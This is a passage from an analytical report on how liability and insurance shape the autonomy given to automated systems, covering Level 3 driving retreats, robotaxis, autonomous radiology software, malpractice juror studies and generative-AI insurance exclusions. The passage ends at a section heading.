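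According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW's Level 2 alternative costs €1,450, about a quarter as much as its Level 3 system, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. BMW can sell it in 60 countries under one certification. Most drivers would probably get more use from hands-free driving at full motorway speed than from being allowed to read in a traffic jam.

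Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep and Peugeot, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 technology was ready for deployment, but it never sold the system. Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) reports that by August the company acknowledged it had not launched the system because market demand was limited, though it insisted that the technology was available and ready. Three people familiar with the program told Reuters that high costs and technological challenges also played a part. Neither account mentions liability.

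The four tests for a real choice give different results for the three companies:

| Test | Mercedes | BMW | Stellantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at Level 3 | Yes, in customers' cars | Yes, in customers' cars | Unclear; the company and insiders disagree |
| Law allowed it | Yes, in Germany and on some roads in California and Nevada | Yes, in Germany | Unclear |
| Company chose less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
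| Reason on record | Weak demand, high cost, difficult certification | Demand too low for a profit | Limited demand |
| Result | Qualifies where Level 3 was legal | Qualifies in Germany | Does not qualify |

Mercedes and BMW therefore made real choices, but the main reason they gave does not meet the definition of a restraint. Their customers did not want to pay thousands of euros for a car that drove itself only in slow traffic, though they did not object to a car driving itself.

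### Did liability matter anyway?

The argument that liability caused the retreat comes mainly from analysts. In April 2026 S&P Global attributed the shift from Level 3 to advanced Level 2 systems mainly to liability, development costs and regulatory hurdles, and also gave weight to weak demand. Its analysts inferred the role of liability from the rules, under which the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and the driver at Level 2. They cited no carmaker's statement that liability had caused its decision.

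Liability could still have contributed indirectly. S&P Global suggests that manufacturers limited Level 3 systems to low speeds and good weather because they would be responsible for the systems' mistakes. Those limits made the systems less useful, so fewer people bought them. If that is right, Mercedes and BMW could be telling the truth about weak demand, and liability could be one of its causes.

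Technical problems and the law also account for some of the limits. Mueller told Hawkins that cameras struggle with glare and low light, so Drive Pilot also needed lidar, a laser sensor. Mercedes had trouble getting lidar and ended its contract with the supplier Luminar in 2024. The law explains less of the speed limit. A United Nations regulation has allowed Level 3 cars to travel at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, and Germany is one of the few countries to have adopted it, but Drive Pilot never went above 95 km/h. Mercedes may have lacked the technology to go faster safely, or may have been unwilling to take responsibility for crashes at higher speeds, but the public record does not show which.

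Liability looks weaker as a direct cause. The damages a company can expect to pay rise with the number of cars and the hours they drive. Mercedes had perhaps a hundred or so cars in the United States, moving slowly in daytime traffic, so its expected damages must have been small. Developing, testing and mapping cost much the same for a hundred subscribers as for a hundred thousand, so with low sales, those fixed costs hurt Mercedes far more than liability could have.

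Mercedes also did not act as if it were trying to avoid liability. It volunteered to accept responsibility, and Quick reports that the company expected this to help win approval from American regulators. According to WardsAuto, it is now developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and testing a driverless Level 4 S-Class in Abu Dhabi. Both would expose it to larger claims than Drive Pilot did. This evidence is limited, because a company can develop a product and later decide that selling it is too risky.

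The companies' silence about liability is weak evidence either way, because no carmaker gains by telling customers that it fears being sued over its own product. BMW has at least been willing to give an awkward reason before, citing safety concerns when it postponed plans for Level 3 in 2021 (Fortune, 2021).

Safety may still have been a concern in 2026. In *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), TechInsights doubts that demand and profit fully explain the decision, and argues that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver. People who have stopped paying attention may brake too hard or oversteer when they suddenly have to drive. Liability is also hardest to assign during the handover, because the manufacturer and the driver can each blame the other for what happened in those few seconds.

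A manufacturer that retreats to Level 2 still faces some legal risk. Jones describes how a dead driver's family accused Tesla of exaggerating what its Level 2 system could do, and California's motor vehicle department similarly accused the company of false advertising. The difference in liability between the two levels is therefore smaller than one might infer from the SAE chart. Liability probably made Level 3 somewhat less attractive to Mercedes and BMW, but both would likely have dropped these versions anyway because they had so few buyers and such high fixed costs.

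### Eyes-off driving in late 2026

Supervised systems are now spreading faster than those that let drivers look away. Mercedes is giving selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich early access to MB.Drive Assist Pro in December 2026. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that some Californian owners get it the same month and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a niche through 2030 while advanced Level 2 systems become the norm.

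Tesla is the best-known example of the supervised approach. Its Full Self-Driving system drives in cities and on highways, but the driver remains liable, as S&P Global noted in April. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in October that a Tesla, reportedly in Full Self-Driving mode, had struck and killed a pedestrian on a California interstate. Because Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, the first question after such a crash is what the driver was doing.

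Some companies and governments are still moving toward Level 3. General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to its large SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*), although it has given no date for the wider rollout. In China, a draft traffic law would make the automaker responsible for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*).

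A law like China's would not necessarily discourage manufacturers. In lecture slides, Bergmann (2026) observes that liability is meant to improve safety but can hold back safer technology, especially when the rules are unclear. A clear rule might raise a carmaker's share of the damages and still make the product easier to sell, because the company could estimate the cost and include it in the price.

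### Why robotaxi companies accept the liability

Robotaxi companies are expanding even though they take on more responsibility than the maker of a Level 3 car, because they have no driver to share it with. Walford's November 2026 news roundup describes Waymo, the largest American operator, as growing toward 20,000 vehicles. Walford reported that by December a fully driverless service had opened on the Las Vegas Strip and fleets were growing on three continents.

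The main reason is that the driver of a private car supervises it for free, so the carmaker's cost of review (c in the review condition) is close to zero. By removing the need for the driver's attention, the carmaker gains only what customers will pay for the right to look away. For Drive Pilot, that was at most $2,500 a year per car in the United States.

A taxi company saves wages by removing the driver. If a robotaxi runs 16 hours a day and a driver would cost $20 an hour, the saving is $116,800 a year per car, nearly 47 times the price of a Drive Pilot subscription. The operator could spend tens of thousands of dollars on claims, remote staff and better sensors and still save money. If it kept a driver in every car, it would pay for the equipment without saving any wages. The same saving attracts developers of driverless trucks, such as Aurora.

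A robotaxi's equipment also gets far more use than a private car's. The robotaxi in this example drives 5,840 hours a year, while a private owner might spend a hundred in the traffic jams where Drive Pilot worked. The cost of redundant brakes and laser sensors is therefore spread over many more hours, all of which can bring in fares.

A fleet operator also has more control over the risk than a carmaker does. It decides where its cars go, keeps their sensors clean and can take the whole fleet off the road if it finds a fault, whereas a carmaker's customers may skip repairs or fall asleep at the wheel. Bergmann's slides set out the principle that the costs of accidents should fall on whoever controls, causes or benefits from the risk, and a robotaxi operator does all three. German law also favors the fleet model, since driverless Level 4 cars may run only in approved areas, and a technical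 supervisor must monitor them and be able to shut the driving system off.

Robotaxis also avoid the handover to an inattentive driver. Hawkins reports that Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, considered Level 3 too dangerous and worked only on Level 4. Their passengers never have to take over, so after a crash nobody can argue that a passenger should have reacted sooner.

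The liability is still substantial. Cruise stopped its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet and California suspended Cruise's license. A company whose only business is one fleet can lose all its revenue after one crash, while a carmaker that withdraws a driving feature can keep selling cars.

Mercedes is now trying the fleet model itself, developing its robotaxi S-Class with partners, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, and exploring a service with Uber. The company says some of its other Level 4 projects are aimed at private customers. Those customers would have to pay enough to cover the extra equipment and the liability, and most of Drive Pilot's potential buyers would not pay even for Level 3.

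## Liability for diagnosis and the doctor who still signs

An American doctor who signs a diagnosis is responsible for it whether or not software helped, whereas a driver who switches on a Level 3 system passes some of the responsibility for the driving to the carmaker. Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep radiologists, the specialists who read X-rays and other scans, in charge of the reading, though for most scans hospitals could not legally do otherwise.

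### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor had a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. In the United States a lay jury usually decides whether there was a breach, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The jurors hear experts hired by each side and judge what a reasonably careful doctor would have done.

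Suppose software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and both miss a tumor. The jury will ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen it, and the software's mistake is not in itself a defense. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), hospitals may share the liability, but no federal statute divides it between doctors and the AI systems that influence their decisions. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure to liability.

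The doctor's signature helps protect those companies. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients who sue a developer may also be unable to learn how the product works or to show that it caused the harm, according to Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief. The defendants may blame one another or have contracts that shift liability between them.

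A radiologist's check can therefore save a hospital money even when it catches no errors. Suppose a missed tumor costs $400,000 in damages, and an independent radiologist's insurer pays $300,000 of it. The hospital's loss per error (L in the review condition) is $100,000 if the radiologist signed and $400,000 if the software worked alone. The saving mostly disappears if the hospital employs the radiologist and pays for the insurance itself.

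### What the FDA lets software do alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has two routes for imaging software, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Assistive software can sort or mark scans, but a licensed physician must read each scan and sign the report. Autonomous software can read scans without a physician.

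The FDA requires the maker of an assistive tool to show only that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. If the tool is autonomous, the maker must also show that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurry one or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA requires more because a defect in software that nobody checks could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. As of 2025, the agency had cleared more than 700 radiology products, and only a few could work without a physician.

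Where the FDA has cleared no autonomous product for reading a type of scan, a hospital that pays radiologists to read it is not choosing less autonomy than the law allows, even if it also fears lawsuits. Most of American radiology therefore cannot serve as evidence about restraint. Liability may still influence which products developers build, since a developer that makes an assistive product faces a lower standard of proof and leaves a doctor responsible for the result. This explanation is inferred from developers' incentives rather than drawn from documented motives.

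IDx-DR is one of the exceptions. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and the FDA lets it do so without a doctor reading the images. The conditions are strict:

- The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease.
- The software needs two photographs centered on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
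- If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the images, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye care professional.

Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, also gives clinics a contractual indemnity. If a clinic follows the FDA label exactly, the company will reimburse damages caused by the software's misclassifications. Works in Progress presents the indemnity as the answer to a shortage of malpractice cover, since some insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

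For a clinic that follows the label, the indemnity brings L close to zero for the software's own errors. The clinic still bears the loss if it screens a child or a patient who already has the diagnosis. The indemnity is worth only as much as the company and its product liability insurance can pay. The narrow label probably makes it affordable, because it defines in advance which errors the company must pay for. Defining those errors would be much harder for a product that accepted any patient and any image.

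### ChestLink and the hospital that still checks

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, works alone on an even narrower task. It reports the chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit says it was the first developer to obtain a European Class IIb certificate for such autonomous reporting.

*Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, an article in Diagnostic Imaging, describes a test of ChestLink that appears to be independent. Michael Andersen of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen and colleagues ran the software on existing X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. Their study was published in the journal *Radiology*. No hospital in the study relied on the software to treat anyone.

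| X-rays correctly identified | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (1,100) | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Abnormal and critical (617) | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Normal (429) | 28% | 91.8% |

The first row makes the radiologists look far worse than they were. ChestLink is designed only to avoid missing anything, so it flags most normal X-rays as suspicious. A radiologist who did the same would send many healthy people for more tests. Andersen and colleagues therefore call the comparison of accuracy "not meaningful." Radiologists at these hospitals also do not routinely report unremarkable findings, which made up nearly two-thirds of the abnormalities missing from their reports.

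ChestLink would have reported 130 of the X-rays alone. It correctly cleared 120 of them, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the sample, with a higher share among outpatients (11.6%) than in emergency departments (6.2%). The other 10 were abnormal X-rays that it passed as normal, so about one in 13 of its reports would have been wrong. Only one of the 10 errors, a missed subtle sign of pneumonia, was critical. The error rate among these reports would probably be lower in a clinic with healthier patients, since 72% of the X-rays in this sample were abnormal.

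Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018. The two first tried to automate whole reports, but found it too difficult to give the software the relevant clinical context, so they settled on separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones. In a validation on about 20,000 X-rays, ChestLink could report 15–20% of them as normal with 99.9% sensitivity, which means it missed about one in a thousand abnormal X-rays. These figures come from Oxipit's own case study. Leiden "has not yet transitioned to fully autonomous reporting", according to the same study, and a physician still validates the results.

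Oxipit says that Dutch medical law and the European Union's AI Act require a physician to validate a diagnosis before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. If so, Leiden is not choosing less autonomy. But this is a vendor's summary of the law, and it is hard to reconcile with a certificate for reporting without a radiologist. Leiden's radiologists had also worried about liability, and the hospital is working on insurance and ways to share responsibility. The case is best graded "unclear", because either a legal requirement or a fear of liability would lead the hospital to require the same physician check.

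The hospital would save little time by dropping the check. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each used to take three to four minutes to read. If ChestLink reported 15–20% of them on its own, the hospital would save 170 to 310 hours a year, or at most about eight weeks of one person's work.

A rough calculation with American pay shows why a hospital might keep the check even if it were allowed to drop it. The average radiologist earns $520,000 a year, according to Works in Progress. Over 2,000 hours, that is $260 an hour, or about $15 for an X-ray that takes three and a half minutes. Checking all 130 of the X-rays that ChestLink passed in Andersen's study would therefore cost about $2,000. If the check caught the one critical miss, it would pay for itself as long as the miss would have cost the hospital more than $2,000, as a malpractice claim easily could. But one miss is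 too few to establish a rate. If the software missed a critical finding only once in 10,000 reports, the break-even loss would be about $150,000, and the decision would depend much more on who was liable.

### What radiologists disagree about

*AI and Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, summarizes a debate at the society's 2025 meeting between two University of Pennsylvania radiologists over whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so interpreting them does not require a medical degree and AI can do it. Warren Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough to do this alone. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

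Supporters of automation can also point to the shortage of radiologists. Oxipit cites a British estimate that the country has over 30% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. At Leiden, about half of all chest X-rays are normal, and residents on night and weekend shifts had to read many of them with little senior help. Willem Grootjans, who heads imaging services there, says autonomous AI "lets us stop doing tasks we no longer need to do."

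Requiring a radiologist to review the AI's work gives up much of that benefit. Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford whom RSNA asked to assess the debate, cited a trial with nearly 12,000 X-rays in which an AI assistant cut reading time by 15%, from about 189 seconds to 160. A report that nobody has to read saves all of that time. Hong added that correcting a draft can take as much effort as writing one.

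Hong nevertheless concluded that AI is not ready to sign reports. She estimated that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain statements with no basis in the material the model received, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. Across the four generative models she compared, 5% to 55% of reports had such errors. She expects developers to solve this problem soon, but better models will not solve the other problem she named, the lack of any legal framework for deciding who is responsible when AI misses something.

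The first of these objections weakens Jha's claim less than the second. The invented statements come from models that write full reports, while a product like ChestLink only has to decide whether an X-ray is normal. The more relevant technical doubt is whether such software works equally well at every hospital. Works in Progress reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, and that 38% of the models that disclosed their test sites in 2024 had used only one. In Andersen's study, however, ChestLink's sensitivity was above 96% at all four hospitals.

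### When jurors side with the machine

Liability can also push doctors toward accepting the machine's recommendations. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, Sheppard and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a randomized study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one simulated case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had flagged the abnormality.

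*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% did when it had flagged a missed cancer. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. They include jurors who would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so they don't measure the AI's effect alone. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI made mistakes, which suggests that people otherwise assume it is usually right.

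Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar pattern for treatment. In their scenario, a hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and she came to harm. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

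Arranging the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

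In every group, doctors were rated higher for giving a particular dose when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among Americans, but only for the nonstandard dose among German physicians and only for the standard dose among other Germans. An AI recommendation can give some protection to a doctor who departs from usual practice, but overriding the AI to give standard care may reduce a doctor's protection.

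The American results repeat those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an experiment with 2,000 adults, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences are mostly less than half a point, and real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024, before many people had much experience with medical AI.

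These experiments suggest that liability gives a hospital a reason to keep a doctor's signature on the report, but gives the doctor a reason not to contradict the software, at least when it flags a problem. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order follow-up scans they consider unnecessary. If they do so whenever the AI flags a problem, a doctor still signs the report, but the AI's output in effect determines who gets another scan.

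A hospital can reduce the pressure by having radiologists read each scan twice, first without the AI and then with its result. In a later mock trial by the same research group, which Penn State announced in March 2026, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that fewer jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan twice in this way. The second reading would take up some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

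### Who should answer for agents

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, described "a standoff" between many health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson said that in most states the provider is liable if a patient is harmed. Hospitals are particularly worried that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

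Agents make the existing rule harder to defend, because a clinician may not know why an agent took a particular step and may not learn of it until later. Anderson sees signs that developers will accept some liability, such as the malpractice insurance that Doctronic obtained while testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. But his account is one person's description of a negotiation, and he names no hospital that held back a working agent, so it does not provide a qualifying case.

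In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, proposed a way to divide the liability. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) summarizes the rule as holding each party liable according to its authority, its access to information and its ability to prevent harm.

| Party | What it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Developer | What it designs and builds |
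| Hospital or health system | Where and how it puts the AI to work |
| Physician | The clinical judgment that the physician can meaningfully exercise |

The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product to be liable for any resulting harm.

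The AMA represents doctors and, unsurprisingly, wants to move liability away from them. Others would leave more of it with doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA's position, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Cohen told the same publication that he was surprised by how much the federation emphasized physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

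A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go much further than the AMA. It would let a state license a company to diagnose and treat patients through AI without a human supervising each case. The company would owe its patients the duties of a provider, but the physician it named as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI did. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Nonalgorithmic objects that patients would no longer have someone they could question and whom a medical board could discipline.

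The AMA's proposal could lead hospitals to give machines more autonomy, even though it comes from a physicians' group. If developers had to pay for their products' errors, a hospital's L would fall and it would have less reason to pay for a check, although developers would presumably raise their prices to cover the risk. The proposal would also make a token signature less useful. If a hospital gave radiologists ten seconds to approve each AI report, the radiologists could argue that they had no chance to exercise meaningful judgment, and the hospital would be responsible for the pace it had set. It would then have to pay for a real check or accept liability for working without one.

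## What insurers cover when no person reviews the decision

An organization that is liable for its system's errors can insure against the cost. This usually makes autonomy easier to afford, but insurers can limit autonomy by charging more for unreviewed work, covering only reviewed work, or refusing to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from coverage, but a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah says it has malpractice insurance for the AI itself.

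### How an insurer's terms change the decision

An insurer estimates how often a client's system will err and what the errors will cost. It then sets a price, adds conditions or excludes the risk, and the client decides how to respond. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a year and makes 50 errors without review or 10 with it. Review costs $20,000 and each error costs $1,000. An insurer that prices by risk would charge the expected losses plus 20% for its expenses and profit.

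| Insurer's terms | Company's yearly cost without review | Company's yearly cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover for a flat $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Full cover, priced by risk | $60,000 | $32,000 |
| Cover only for reviewed cases | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| No cover for AI errors, reviewed or not | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Only the flat premium discourages review, because the insurer pays for every error and the company gains nothing by preventing one. Economists call this moral hazard. A complete exclusion encourages review, even if its wording never mentions it, because the company pays for its own errors and saves $1,000 each time a reviewer catches one.

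The exclusion and the review requirement have different effects when the reviewer approves everything. If the insurer covers only reviewed cases, the reviewer's signature still shifts the cost of all 50 errors to the insurer, at least until the insurer notices and raises the price. Under the exclusion, the company pays for all 50 errors and has also wasted $20,000 on review. The exclusion therefore gives the company a reason to pay for review only if the review catches errors. It may also lead the company to drop the AI entirely, because work done only by people stays insured.

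### Why a shared fault costs more to insure

Insurers can plan for errors that happen independently. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss caused by an employee's mistake. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $1 million. It will receive more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years on average, so $2 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

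Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a faulty update causes the loss at every client at once. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but in most years the insurer pays nothing, and about once a century it owes $100 million. It has to have that money available, and investors who supply it want a return. If they want 10% a year, the premiums look like this:

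| | Independent human errors | Shared software fault | Shared fault, with reviewers who stop 80% of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Money needed for a bad year | $2 million | $100 million | About $20 million |
| Yearly premium per client | $1,200 | $11,000 | $2,200 |

In this example, review lowers each client's average loss by only $800 a year but could lower its premium by $8,800, so an insurer has a much stronger reason to want human review than the error rate alone would give it. The larger saving depends on reviewers at different clients making different mistakes. If the faulty model gives a wrong answer that looks plausible to everyone, most reviewers may approve it, and the insurer still needs close to $100 million.

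The example is extreme, because software faults rarely hit every client and insurers can cap their total payout, but the worry behind it is real. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, reports that insurers are pulling back because AI systems are opaque, the losses they cause are hard to model, and the harm could be systemic.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

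Many older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. ISO, which writes standard policy forms and is part of the data company Verisk, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 so that insurers could remove this cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already introduced a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

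| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI |

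The ISO forms apply when an injury arises out of generative AI. They define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes chatbots and the language models inside most AI agents. It is less clear whether it includes software that only sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal, which would depend on how a court read "responses".

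Verisk's descriptions of the ISO forms and the published extracts of Berkley's wording make no exception for output that a person has reviewed. If a chatbot drafts faulty safety instructions, an employee approves them and a customer is hurt, the injury arguably arises out of generative AI. The company could respond that the injury arose from the employee's decision to approve them. Courts have yet to settle such arguments, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

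Adding a human reviewer would do even less to restore cover under Berkley's exclusion. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a client's policies and procedures for AI, and to the client's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. A claim that the client supervised its AI badly would therefore be excluded too.

The ISO forms make little difference to what an agent's mistakes would cost many companies. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and physical damage, along with certain wrongs such as libel. An agent that pays the wrong supplier or misquotes a price usually causes a purely financial loss, which such a policy would not have covered anyway. Errors and omissions policies do cover many financial losses to clients, so Berkley's exclusion matters more for work that could cause such losses.

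There is little evidence about how many insurers use the exclusions. McMullin has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, and expects most lines of insurance to adopt some version quickly. But she points out that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells cover to companies that lose it through these exclusions.

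These sources describe what insurers and their lawyers are doing, but they name no deployer that added a reviewer, or otherwise reduced its system's autonomy, because of an exclusion. Fenwick advises companies to check their policies, negotiate better wording and consider a captive, an insurer that a company owns itself. These are all ways to pay for losses, and none puts a person back in charge. A captive leaves the losses within the company's own group, so the company still has a reason to prevent them.

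Deployers may have trouble responding to exclusions because they can't easily tell which losses are uninsured. Fenwick explains that cover often depends on how the injured party frames a claim. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants could lead to a discrimination claim under one policy and a claim about the directors' oversight under another, and each policy may have its own AI exclusion. A company in this position does not know its own L in the review condition.

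### Malpractice cover that depends on a physician

A review requirement in malpractice insurance would directly limit how much autonomy hospitals give software. According to Works in Progress, some insurers do not cover a hospital that uses software to report X-rays unless a radiologist checks each report.

This evidence comes secondhand from a magazine, and the exact wording of a policy matters. If a radiologist approves 50 normal X-rays with one click, for example, the insurer and the hospital could disagree about whether anyone reviewed them. The magazine's account is not enough to resolve that disagreement or to establish how many hospitals have such policies.

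Even if the wording is common, it probably changes few decisions now, since American hospitals need a physician for most scans anyway. The requirement would matter mainly for products that work alone, like IDx-DR, whose maker offers clinics an indemnity instead. It would matter much more if the FDA began clearing many such products.

### Doctronic's insured prescriptions

Doctronic, a health technology company, shows how insurance can help a system gain autonomy. Its AI renews prescriptions in Utah for about 190 common drugs, such as those for high blood pressure and depression, but it can't write new prescriptions, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene.

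The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national database, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, set out three phases:

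1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

A human checks the AI's decisions in the first phase but not in the second, though pharmacists can still refer a renewal to a doctor. In January 2026, Doctronic's founders described a somewhat different plan, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10% (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*).

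Utah has since adopted the stricter version of the first phase. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the state must approve the move to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs. If the groups match those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them can advance.

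#### What the insurance does

Doctronic told Nolan that its malpractice policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. Nolan's article does not name the insurer or give the policy's price, limit or conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the insurer requires a doctor's review or would reduce the premium for one.

Before enrolling a patient, companies in Utah's pilots must either insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly includes risks from AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A small company that could not afford to insure itself would therefore need to find an insurer. But a company with enough money could insure itself and take part without any outside insurer examining its system.

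Insurance pays only for losses the company owes, and at first it was unclear how much Doctronic would owe. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah now prohibits companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list a change to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

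The law on liability is still unsettled. Each renewal goes out under a doctor's license, and the state agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled. That agreement does not stop patients from suing. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible as a signing doctor would be, mostly because no one has brought such a case.

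#### The medical board's objection

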